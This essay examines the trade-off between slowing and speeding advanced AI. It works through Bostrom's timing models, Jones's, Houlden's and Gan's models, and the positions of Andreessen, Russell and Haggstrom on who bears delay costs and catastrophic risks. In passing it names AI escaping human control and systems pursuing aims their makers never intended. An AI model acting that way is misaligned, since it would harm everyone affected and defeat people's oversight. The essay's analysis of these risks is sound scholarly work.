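# Who bears the costs of slowing AI and who bears the risks of speeding it

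## What is being traded, and what does each side accuse the other of?

The debate over how fast to develop advanced AI is about a trade between two kinds of loss. AI that could find cures and create wealth on a large scale would save lives, so more people die the longer it takes to arrive. The same AI might also kill a large part of humanity or escape human control, and more time to prepare might make that less likely. Critics of slowing down accuse its supporters of leaving the sick and the poor to die. The supporters answer that companies racing ahead are gambling with everyone's lives, including those of the sick and the poor.

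### The terms of the trade

Slowing means deliberately reducing the pace at which companies develop or deploy the most capable AI systems. The term covers very different proposals. A 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes a milder version, in which a company with a technical lead uses it to take extra precautions, then resumes once a competitor catches up. At the far end, according to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a worldwide ban, with no time limit, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

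Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, and the largest hopes and fears about AI are about it. Bostrom hopes it will bring cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing.

The delay cost is the death, illness and poverty that AI would have prevented had it arrived earlier. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That figure is a rough upper limit on the deaths a year's delay could cause, and the true number would reach it only if AI ended all death on the day it arrived. If cures would have come in 2040 and a pause in 2027 pushes them back to 2041, the pause harms the people who die of something curable between 2040 and 2041. A patient who dies in 2027 would have died with or without the pause.

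Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control, with extinction as the extreme case. Deaths caused by a delay would occur steadily and look like any other deaths. A catastrophe may never happen, but if it did, it could kill nearly everyone at once.

How these two losses compare depends heavily on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, the choice should depend only on the interests of people who exist now or who will exist whatever we do. On an impersonal view, the good lives of possible future people also count.

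On a hypothetical island of a thousand people, a disease kills most of them by sixty. A doctor offers to treat the whole island at once, with a 90 per cent chance of giving everyone centuries of healthy life and a 10 per cent chance of killing them all. In thirty years she could cut that risk to 1 per cent, but by then the disease will have killed half of the present islanders. If only those thousand people count, they should take the treatment now, because it gives an expected 900 of them a long life, compared with about 495 if they wait. On the same medical facts, they should wait if they also count the generations who could live there after them, because then the survival of the island's population matters most, and waiting raises the odds of that from 90 to 99 per cent.

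Bostrom has argued from both sides of this division. In 2003 he took the impersonal side and argued that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting side and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. Its results favour much shorter delays. In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader complained that the results depended so heavily on this assumption that it should have been stated at the start. The reply was that it was already in the full title, which includes the words "existing people". Bostrom has also said that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct.

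### The charge against caution

The strongest version of the charge against slowing AI is that healthy, well-paid people who campaign for ten more years of preparation are sacrificing other people's lives for their own safety, without those people's consent. The argument is that tens of millions of people die every year, and advanced AI might prevent most of those deaths. A healthy, well-paid person of thirty-five can wait ten years for it, but a person of eighty or someone with a failing heart cannot, and perhaps neither can someone who lives where medical care is poor.

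Different writers make different parts of this argument. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen uses the harshest wording, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (16 October 2023). He thinks medicine is still in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths "a form of murder" if an AI that was prevented from existing could have averted them. He doesn't estimate how many lives would be lost, when cures would arrive or how dangerous AI might be. His claim also covers any deceleration, even a short pause with a good reason behind it.

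Andreessen's manifesto also lists "existential risk" among the names of a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation "against technology and against life". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) concluded that he would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped at the medical passage and left out the list of enemies. Fortune (2023) objected that hardly anyone was seriously asking to slow AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end. The question about lives lost still stands, but the first objection is weaker now, because the kind of ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would stop the general systems that Bostrom expects to produce the cures.

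In his medical passage, Andreessen does not mention the health or income of the people he accuses. That part of the charge appeared in a gentler form the same year. As calls for a moratorium spread in 2023, a Twitter user objected on behalf of people with terminal illnesses who might not live until Christmas. A pause could not have harmed those patients, because the cures had still not come three years later, but the objection does hold for anyone in the same position when the cures are close.

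One advocate of slowing AI took seriously the objection that doing so would delay medical cures, and argued it better than the objector had. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers. AI able to match them could run in enough copies to do the work of hundreds of millions, so a cure for cancer that might have been expected in 2200 could arrive within years of such AI being built. Sceptics replied that researchers are often not the bottleneck. Scientists designed the Covid vaccine very quickly, and most of the wait was for trials and manufacture.

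Bostrom gave the fullest version in 2026, and a short notice that February, Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), brought his abstract to a wider public. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if things go wrong and more to gain if they go well, and that many of them cannot wait for better odds. He concludes that, other things equal, they should prefer an earlier launch than people who are secure and satisfied.

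Bostrom extends this argument in a footnote. If the people with influence over deployment always come from a group that is "neither very old nor very sick", it will be in their interest to wait for decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them. He accuses nobody here, and he expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most circumstances. Still, the charge depends on this mechanism, which explains how decent people, each sensibly looking after their own interests, could keep delaying a cure that others need now.

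### The charge against speed

Critics of speeding up AI, in turn, often compare it to Russian roulette. In 2023 Tamlyn Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy published an article arguing that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette, and Bostrom also traces the comparison to remarks that Stuart Russell made in Geneva in 2024. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, used it again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He told the news agency AFP that for governments to let private entities play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth" is "a total dereliction of duty" (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*).

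The duty in that sentence belongs to governments. Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would each like to disarm but cannot do so alone, because their investors would fire them. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, compares this situation to Cold War nuclear stockpiling, when each power built weapons because it feared its rival would pull ahead. On this account, the fault lies mainly in a race that no company can leave by itself and that governments have failed to stop.

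Bostrom opens his abstract by rejecting the roulette comparison. He proposes instead a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to risk an operation. Unlike someone who chooses to play Russian roulette, the patient is already dying before making the choice. Bostrom is right that the roulette image leaves out the people who will die without the technology. But a heart patient who chooses surgery consents to risk only her own life, while in Russell's roulette image a few companies put everyone's lives at risk.

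### What both sides concede

Much of the camp that wants to slow AI recognizes that delay could hurt sick people, and much of the camp that wants to speed it up recognizes the danger, contrary to the slogans.

The advocate of slowing who addressed the Twitter objection in 2023 had grandparents in their nineties and thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. The writer still wanted to go slower because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom attacks Bostrom's paper as reckless in *Full speed ahead!*, but agrees that the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if someone builds a superintelligence that shares human aims. Bostrom reads even Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

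Those who favor building AI quickly make concessions too. Bostrom writes that developing superintelligence brings "unprecedented risks", and he proposes moving quickly until the capability exists, then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay early in 2026 on the ways AI could go badly wrong, from systems that pursue aims their makers never intended to the concentration of power in a few hands. In Haggstrom's account, Amodei still insisted that pushing ahead was the only way to go, though by September he was calling on the industry to pace itself. Russell points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said on the record that AI could lead to human extinction. Russell also reports that other executives have told him much the same in private, but nobody else can check this.

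Andreessen makes no such concession in the passage on murder, and some people on the other side surely think the promised cures are a fantasy. But much of the dispute is between people who expect both the cures and the danger to be real.

### Four disputes in one

What they disagree about is several things at once, and an argument that wins on one of them often gets credit for the rest.

The two sides disagree about how much harm would come from slowing AI and how much from speeding it up. The answer depends on forecasts of when AI would deliver cures, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much safer a year of delay would make us. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching at once is better than never launching as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that outcome is almost certain, so the same arithmetic could lead them to oppose launching.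 Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is about these estimates.

The two sides also disagree about who gains and who loses. The total of benefits and harms can favour speed even if most of the benefits go to people who were already well off, and it can favour delay even if the old bear nearly all of the harm. So Bostrom's claim that the sick and the poor have the most to gain doesn't follow from the total, and neither does the reply that a catastrophe would kill them along with everybody else.

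People who agreed on every estimate, and on who bears what share of the costs and risks, could still disagree about whether imposing a risk is worse than withholding a benefit. In using the word "murder", Andreessen assumes that stopping a cure from existing is morally the same as killing the person it would have saved. Russell's comparison to Russian roulette relies on the idea that pointing a loaded gun at people wrongs them even if the chamber turns out to be empty.

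The last dispute is over who may choose. Someone can think that speed is the better bet and still deny that a handful of companies may make that bet for eight billion people. Haggstrom's main complaint against Bostrom concerns consent, which he finds no mention of in Bostrom's paper. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but not every person, since requiring that would amount to a ban. The same demand applies to those who would slow AI down, because a long worldwide ban would also bind billions of people, some of whom would die before it was lifted.

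## How much risk reduction would justify a year's delay?

Bostrom counts 62 million deaths a year, about 0.75 per cent of a world population of roughly 8.3 billion. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would let 0.75 per cent of humanity die, while extinction would kill everyone. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would therefore roughly break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points, say from 10 per cent to 9.25. A larger reduction would save lives on balance.

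On these terms, someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent can justify a year's delay if they believe a year of work would remove about a twenty-seventh of that risk. If they put the risk at half a per cent, even removing all of it would not be enough.

### Corrections to the crude sum

The break-even figure would fall to about 0.37 points if AI prevented only half of all deaths, and to under 0.08 if it prevented a tenth.

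Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the break-even risk reduction further. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured whatever was killing them but didn't stop them ageing, they might gain ten years each, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average living person. With those numbers, a year's delay breaks even if it cuts extinction risk by 0.19 percentage points. If AI also reversed ageing, this correction would disappear, because a rescued eighty-year-old would gain as many years as a rescued child. A good part of the case for hurry therefore depends on reversing ageing, which is a much bolder forecast than curing particular diseases.

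The break-even figure also depends on the chance that the launch goes wrong, because people who die waiting would have lived only if an earlier launch had succeeded. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, a fifth of them would have died anyway, and the figure drops from 0.75 to 0.6 percentage points.

The lives lost to a delay are those AI would have saved later, not those of everyone who dies during the pause, and the losses can be spread over several years. Suppose AI-designed treatments would prevent 5 million deaths in their first year, 15 million in the second, 30 million in the third and 60 million in every year after that. If the treatments all arrive a year late, the world loses 5 million lives in the first year, 10 million in the second (5 million saved instead of 15 million), 15 million in the third and 30 million in the fourth. After that, the same number of lives are saved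 each year with or without the delay. The total loss is 60 million, the number saved in one year once the treatments reach their full effect. The crude sum of deaths during the pause is therefore about right on the size of the loss, but wrong about when the deaths occur and who dies.

The total shrinks if ordinary medicine would have prevented some of the same deaths by then, or if a year's pause delays the cures by less than a year, which could happen if companies keep adding chips and data centres during it.

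### Launch now or never

Bostrom's first and simplest model, which compares launching at once with never launching, counts years of life. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that rejuvenation would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

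(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as present ones, it would go back up to 67 per cent.

Bostrom has said in discussion of the paper that the 97 per cent figure means only that launching at a lower risk would raise life expectancy on the model's assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model also compares launching with never launching, an option few people defend, and it allows only two results, a very long life or a quick death. Some readers objected that a botched launch might leave people alive in conditions worse than death, and anyone who takes that possibility seriously should set the limit below 97 per cent.

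### How long to wait

The second model lets safety research reduce the risk over time while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Bostrom derives the best moment to launch as

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here t* is the number of years to wait, ln is the natural logarithm, and p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. The yearly death rate is m₀ before launch (he sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m₁ after a successful launch (1/1,400). The speed of safety progress is r. If the risk shrinks by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), so a yearly fall of 10 per cent gives an r of about 0.105. When the quantity in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

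The formula gives the point at which waiting longer stops being worthwhile. If the current risk is p, waiting another year reduces it by about r × p. The loss from waiting is the share of people who die that year, m₀, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have saved them, 1 − p. The survivors still live that year, which reduces the loss by m₁. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the rule of launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

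If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, that threshold is 18.6 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes about 9.4 years to reach it, and one that starts at 20 per cent takes about 8 months. A risk of 5 per cent is already below the threshold, so under the model, no wait is justified. The table gives the formula's results for other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
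|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Under the model, the optimal delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is enormous. For someone pessimistic about safety research, the optimal choice may therefore be to launch immediately despite a 50 per cent chance of extinction, because they expect the odds to barely improve before they die.

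Once the gain in lifespan is large, its exact size makes little difference to the timing. Raising the assumed lifespan from 1,400 years to a million shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. But if success added just 20 years of life, the wait from a 50 per cent risk would be about 19.5 years.

The assumed death rate matters a great deal, and the model's choice biases the result against waiting. A constant 2.5 per cent a year gives people 40 more years on average, but it also implies more than 200 million deaths next year, compared with a real figure of about 62 million. Real mortality is low for most of life and then climbs. Putting the actual 0.75 per cent into the formula lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 20 years and the 8-month wait to about 11 years. Those figures are somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, and a 5 per cent risk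 still justifies no delay. But Bostrom's finding that a moderate risk justifies only a brief wait depends heavily on this simplification. At his 18.6 per cent threshold, another year has to remove about 2 points of risk to be worthwhile, whereas a crude calculation from the actual death rate gives about 0.6.

### Impatience and caution

So far a year of life many centuries from now has counted as much as next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 per cent, so that each year counts for 3 per cent less than the year before. An expected 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years today, and the ordinary remaining life of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is now worth less than twice the ordinary one, down from 35 times, and the limit in the launch-or-never model falls from 97 per cent to 44 per cent.

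If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, discounting lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3 when the initial risk is 50 per cent, and from 8 months to 2.6 years when it is 20 per cent. An initial risk of 5 per cent still gives no wait. Discounting instead shortens the wait if life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer, because an impatient person also dislikes putting off the better life. If each year of that life counts double, the same discount rate shortens the wait for an initial risk of 50 per cent from 9.2 years to 6.7.

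Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot, although the gamble leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom models this reluctance by making each extra year add less value than the one before, and he bases the rate of decline on studies in health economics. In the example with discounting and doubled quality, this lengthens the wait modestly, from 6.7 years to a little over 8. The change probably understates most people's reluctance to take a one-off gamble with everyone's lives, since the studies measured how people value the length of their own.

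### Why Bostrom would pause late

Bostrom's simpler models also assume that safety improves at a steady rate, an assumption he drops in the more elaborate ones. There he divides the wait into the time until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human-level ability across the board, and a deliberate pause between then and full deployment. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up the safety work. He assumes that progress is then very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, slower for several years and very slow after that.

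On that schedule, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. When the decision-maker can also change the speed of the first part, it is often best to hurry through it and reach the productive period sooner. In one case where AGI would arrive in five years by default, the launch comes after 1.3 years.

He then adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. Such tests can expose a terrible system, because it will fail repeatedly, but they can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. With these tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to results rather than a fixed launch date. The rule is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, though it is worth little if the people in charge would ignore a failure.

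An advance in ordinary medicine could lengthen all these pauses. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI. Most of them could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch, with only as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would bring today. Progress in longevity research can therefore partly substitute for speed in AI, though he thinks large falls in mortality are unlikely to come quickly.

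The advice to hurry first and pause later depends on a burst of progress once AGI exists. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect one, but no measurement of it. The advice also depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment, and he points out that any lead one company has over the others is currently only a few months.

### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) weighs danger mainly against income, asking when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary of the results, the best running time is very sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner will tolerate far more total risk if AI also lowers mortality.

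A simple calculation shows why the curvature of utility matters so much. Suppose consumption grows by 10 per cent a year while AI runs, with a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, and both growth and danger end when the planner switches it off. Growth is ten times the risk, so another year of AI is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start. With logarithmic utility, which Jones used in the first model of a lecture to Markus' Academy (2023), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The planner then runs AI for 40 years and accepts a total extinction risk of about 33 per cent. If each doubling adds only half as much welfare as the last one, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 per cent.

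Longer life can justify more risk than greater wealth can, because it doesn't lose its value as people get richer. A wealthy society would gain little from another doubling of income but a lot from another decade of healthy life. The diminishing value of consumption makes a planner reluctant to risk lives for more wealth, but that reason for caution doesn't apply when the benefit is also lives saved. So someone who expects AI to bring mostly wealth should be much more cautious than someone who expects mostly cures.

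In Jones's basic model, pausing to make AI safer brings no benefit. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added growth from other sources and safety progress from pausing or investment. According to an August 2025 correction, the code had been finding local optima instead of global ones, and the best pause was longer than zero for some settings.

### A month early and a month late

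Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the last stretch of AI development month by month, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins with an AI that can automate coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this takeoff takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Danger in this model has two sources. Running a model of a given ability is risky for as long as it runs, and each step up in ability brings a further risk of its own. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. A pause stops the steps and gives researchers time to learn, but the world stays exposed to the model it already has. If m is the share of later danger that a month's research removes, A is the danger still ahead and w is the monthly danger of standing still, a month of pause is worth

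mA − w

At the start of the takeoff, m is 0.086 and w is 0.00235. A is 1.386, which is the 75 per cent risk expressed as a cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard rates summed over the takeoff). This gives a saving of 0.117 in cumulative hazard, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. By the crude calculation, a month's delay breaks even if it lowers that chance by only about 0.06 percentage points.

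The value then falls, and from month 15.9 another month of pause raises the chance of catastrophe. By then the current model is dangerous in itself, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. The turning point comes at month 16.7 if the lab moves its research computing power into safety work during the pause, and at month 14.8 if all the computing power goes to serving customers. These turning points reflect only the risk of catastrophe. Gan counts the services that customers lose during a delay but not the people who die waiting for a cure.

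The value of an early month depends largely on the model's inputs. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 per cent to 40, matching the AI Futures Project's guess about what a regime of outside risk assessments and government caps could achieve. Many forecasters would put the full-speed risk well below 75 per cent. If it were 10 per cent and research were just as productive, the first month would still remove about 0.8 percentage points, more than ten times the crude break-even figure. The result depends mainly on the assumption that one month of research removes over 8 per cent of all later danger, which nobody has measured either.

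Gan and Bostrom seem to give opposite advice about when to pause. One reason is that Bostrom's main models assume that all the danger from AI comes from launching it, so an undeployed AGI harms nobody while researchers study it. In Gan's model, the later systems are already dangerous to operate. Bostrom also considers a version in which the world becomes more dangerous while AGI awaits deployment, and the best pauses are then shorter.

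The other reason is the burst of safety progress that Bostrom expects once researchers have the real system. Gan tests a version of this for a 12-month pause. Making safety research three times as productive by the end of the takeoff does not change the best starting date. Assuming that half of early knowledge becomes useless for later models moves it only to month 2.1. Both changes together move it to month 9.2. A pause then cuts the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the start, so pausing too early in that scenario would lose only 3.1 points of risk reduction.

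A pause can help even when researchers learn nothing during it, because computing power keeps growing while the lab waits, and the lab then passes through the dangerous stages faster. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points in this way, while one that begins after month 12.8 would raise it. This result holds only if catching up faster is not disproportionately dangerous. Bostrom worries that it would be, and lists a build-up of unused computing power among the ways a pause could backfire.

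### Would the same rule approve killing 97 per cent of people?

Bostrom says in his twenty-first footnote that the probability of doom in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. Critics have used this to make a strong objection to the launch-or-never rule. If only the expected fraction matters, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Giving the surviving 3 per cent another 1,400 years each yields an average of 42 years per person, which is more than the 40 they would have without a launch. The rule would therefore justify killing about 8 billion people to give roughly 250 million very long lives, which almost everyone would find monstrous.

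More careful models give a lower acceptable risk, but they have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the timing formula sets the launch at a risk of 18.6 per cent. A bargain with the same expected death toll would kill about 1.5 billion people for certain.

A defender of the bargain might compare it to a fair lottery that picks the victims. Before the draw, everyone faces the same odds, and each person's life expectancy is higher with the lottery than without it. Judged by those prospects, the bargain does not sacrifice any particular group for another. It looks monstrous partly because we imagine that the 3 per cent already know who they are.

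Bostrom has added that equal chances can still produce very unequal results. The lottery leaves most people dead and a few living for centuries, whereas a launch that puts everyone at the same risk leaves either everyone alive or everyone dead. Someone who judges ex post, by what each person ends up with, can therefore object to the lottery as unequal without objecting to the launch on the same grounds. He also suggests that going out and killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, though that reply works better for a bystander than for the company doing the launching.

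These answers do separate the two cases, but they don't make a 97 per cent chance of death more attractive. A person can accept that the odds are fair and still refuse. Bostrom's middle setting for risk aversion lowers the limit only to about 93 per cent, and adding a 3 per cent discount rate still leaves it at about 35 per cent. Anyone who would refuse a much lower risk must have a further reason, such as caring what happens to their children or to humanity after them. For someone who gives future generations any weight, the shared risk is in one respect worse than the lottery, because the lottery leaves 250 million people to carry on.

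The equal-odds defence also holds only if everyone would get the longer lives. If only the richest 3 per cent got them, everyone else would face a risk of death with no gain in years, even if that risk were far below 97 per cent.

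## Do the sick, the old and the poor gain most from speed?

If everyone got the longer lives on the same day, the timing formula in Bostrom's paper could help show whether the sick, the old and the poor would gain most from an early launch. The formula works for one person as well as for the whole world. Replacing the world average of 40 remaining years with one person's remaining years gives the wait that would maximize that person's life expectancy.

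If the risk of dying in the launch starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, someone with 40 years left to live should want to wait about 9.4 years, and someone with 60 years left about 12.7. Someone with 8 years left should want no delay. Waiting a year would cut her risk of dying in the launch by about 5 percentage points, but she has roughly a one-in-eight chance of dying during that year. Since an immediate launch would save her only half the time, the chance of dying while she waits lowers her overall chance of survival by about 6 points, which is more than she gains.

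| Years left | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | none | 3.7 years |
| 20 | none | none | 4.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 40 | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 60 | none | 4 years | 12.7 years | 17.2 years |

If the launch carries a 5 per cent risk, nobody with an ordinary lifespan ahead would gain by waiting, so the young and the old have no reason to disagree about delay. At 80 per cent, even the person with 8 years left should want to wait almost four years. So whether caution sacrifices the sick depends on how dangerous the launch is, even if only their interests count.

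The formula also treats 8 years left as a constant one-in-eight chance of dying each year. That may suit a seriously ill patient, but not someone who is merely old. On rich-country death rates, a person in her early eighties with 8 years left has roughly a 6 per cent chance of dying this year, and the chance rises as she ages. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, she should wait about two years. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has a yearly death rate of about 0.07 per cent, the rate Bostrom assumes for everybody after a successful launch. Waiting adds almost nothing to her risk of dying until middle age, so her best wait is nearer thirty years than 12.7. Realistic death rates therefore lengthen the best wait for both people and make the gap between them much wider.

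### Rich countries and poor ones

How soon people need the benefits of AI depends on how many years they have left. People in poor countries die earlier, but they are also much younger. The *Aging Demographic Data Sheet 2020*, which the Austrian research institute IIASA compiled from United Nations estimates, puts life expectancy at birth at about 63 years in low-income countries and 81 in high-income ones. The median age is 19 in low-income countries and 41 in high-income ones.

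Bostrom concludes that the difference in age narrows the gap in remaining years but does not close it, "let alone reverse" it. The UN figures suggest that the gap does reverse. He gets his world average of 40 remaining years by subtracting median age from life expectancy. The same calculation gives about 44 years in low-income countries and 40 in high-income ones. With those numbers, the formula gives a best wait of 10.2 years for the poor countries and 9.3 for the rich ones.

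This subtraction is crude. People who have survived childhood can expect to reach a greater age than newborns can, and correcting for this probably adds more years in the poor countries, where more children die. Future progress in ordinary medicine should also help those countries more. IIASA expects life expectancy at birth to rise by about seven years in low-income countries and four in high-income ones by 2045–2050.

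People with few years left to live, who have the strongest interest in speed, are also more common in rich countries. IIASA counts people as old once their age group has fewer than 15 years left to live on average. In low-income countries that happens at about 61 for men and 64 for women, roughly nine years earlier than in high-income countries. Even so, low-income countries have about 9 old people by this measure for every 100 younger adults, while high-income countries have about 16.

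Within a single country, poverty does give people a reason to hurry. *Social differences in mortality and life expectancy in Germany* found that women under about fifty with incomes below the poverty line died at 2.2 times the rate of those in the highest income group. For men that age, the ratio was 2.4. Among people over fifty, the ratios were 1.5 for women and 1.9 for men. Adult death rates roughly double every eight years of age, so a doubled rate is a bit like being eight years older. For someone who would otherwise have 40 years left, that shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to a little under 8.

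Age and illness affect people's interest in the timing of AI far more than nationality does. The difference between rich and poor countries is real but small next to the difference between a twenty-year-old and a dying patient. Considering mortality alone, the world's poor have slightly more reason than the rich to wait.

### A better life as well as a longer one

The case that the poor gain most from speed therefore depends on how much better their lives would become. A newborn in 2019 could expect about 56 years of healthy life in a low-income country and about 69 in a high-income country, according to *Longer healthy life, but for how many*. Bostrom's argument also covers hunger, hard labour, insecurity and other hardships that abundance might end.

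In his model, if all future years count equally, making life after the launch ten times as good shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because the extra centuries of life already outweigh everything else. Quality matters more when people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, doubling the quality of life shortens the best wait from 11.3 years to 6.7, and making life ten times as good shortens it to 4.1. So the poor should want an earlier launch than the rich if their quality of life would improve much more and they also care more about the next few decades than about distant centuries.

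Yet if the future is as good as Bostrom hopes, the rich also gain a great deal. Suppose life after the launch would be ten times as good as a poor person's present life and five times as good as a comfortable person's. The best wait before launch would then be 4.1 years for the poor person and 4.7 years for the comfortable one, a difference of only seven months. Bostrom finds that as the expected quality of life rises, its effect on the best wait levels off. In this example, even an infinitely good future would not bring the wait below about 3.6 years. The conflict between rich and poor is larger if AI would lift people out of poverty but do little for those already well off.

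### Should the worse off count for more?

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It is easy to confuse with the fact that poor people often get more out of the same resources. Bostrom illustrates the difference with the example of a hundred-dollar bill, which usually does a poor person more good than a rich one. But even if a rich person would benefit just as much, say because she has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, a prioritarian would rather give the money to the poor person.

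Bostrom argues that giving more weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor favours an earlier launch than his main calculations do, because it moves the best overall date towards the date that is best for them.

In a hypothetical population, half the people have 8 years left to live and half have 60, and the risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The best common wait is about 2.9 years if everyone's years count equally, 1.1 years if the short-lived half count double, and 6 years if the long-lived half count double. Whether prioritarianism favours speed therefore depends on whether the old or the young are worse off, and Bostrom considers four ways to decide which.

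One could measure how badly off people are by the years they have left. An eighty-year-old is then worse off than a child, because she will soon fall ill and die. If the interests of the worse off count for more, AI should be launched earlier.

Counting the years people have already lived gives the opposite answer. The eighty-year-old has lived far longer, so the child has the stronger claim, which favours a later launch. Bostrom rejects this way of counting. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at thirty, and a single dose of medicine that would let one of them live to fifty. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived fewer years so far.

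He thinks total lifespan captures the intuition better, since both patients would otherwise die at thirty and so have equal claims. In rich countries, he suggests, people now aged about eighty can expect the shortest total lives. Children will benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than a newborn probably will. Most people are well under eighty, so by this measure the young are generally better off and the launch should again come earlier. He leaves the question open for poor countries, because high infant mortality lowers newborns' life expectancy there.

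The old and the sick look even worse off to someone who expects ordinary medicine to achieve radical life extension in thirty years, because those who die before then would miss perhaps a century of life rather than a few years.

However, Bostrom's count of total years has a weakness because it ranks people by how long they would live without AI. If the launch goes wrong, the shortest lives will be those of the children it kills, since a child who dies at five has far fewer years than someone who dies at eighty while waiting for AI. A prioritarian who judges ex post, by what each person ends up with, would give great weight to the risk of ending young lives, and could favour a longer wait on the same measure that Bostrom uses to support a shorter one.

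A child with a fatal illness is badly off on any of these counts, because she has few years left, has had few so far and will have a short life in total. Prioritarianism supports haste more clearly for her than for the old or anyone else, if it supports haste for anyone. But it also gives weight to healthy children, who would lose nearly everything in a failed launch.

### Is seventy years enough?

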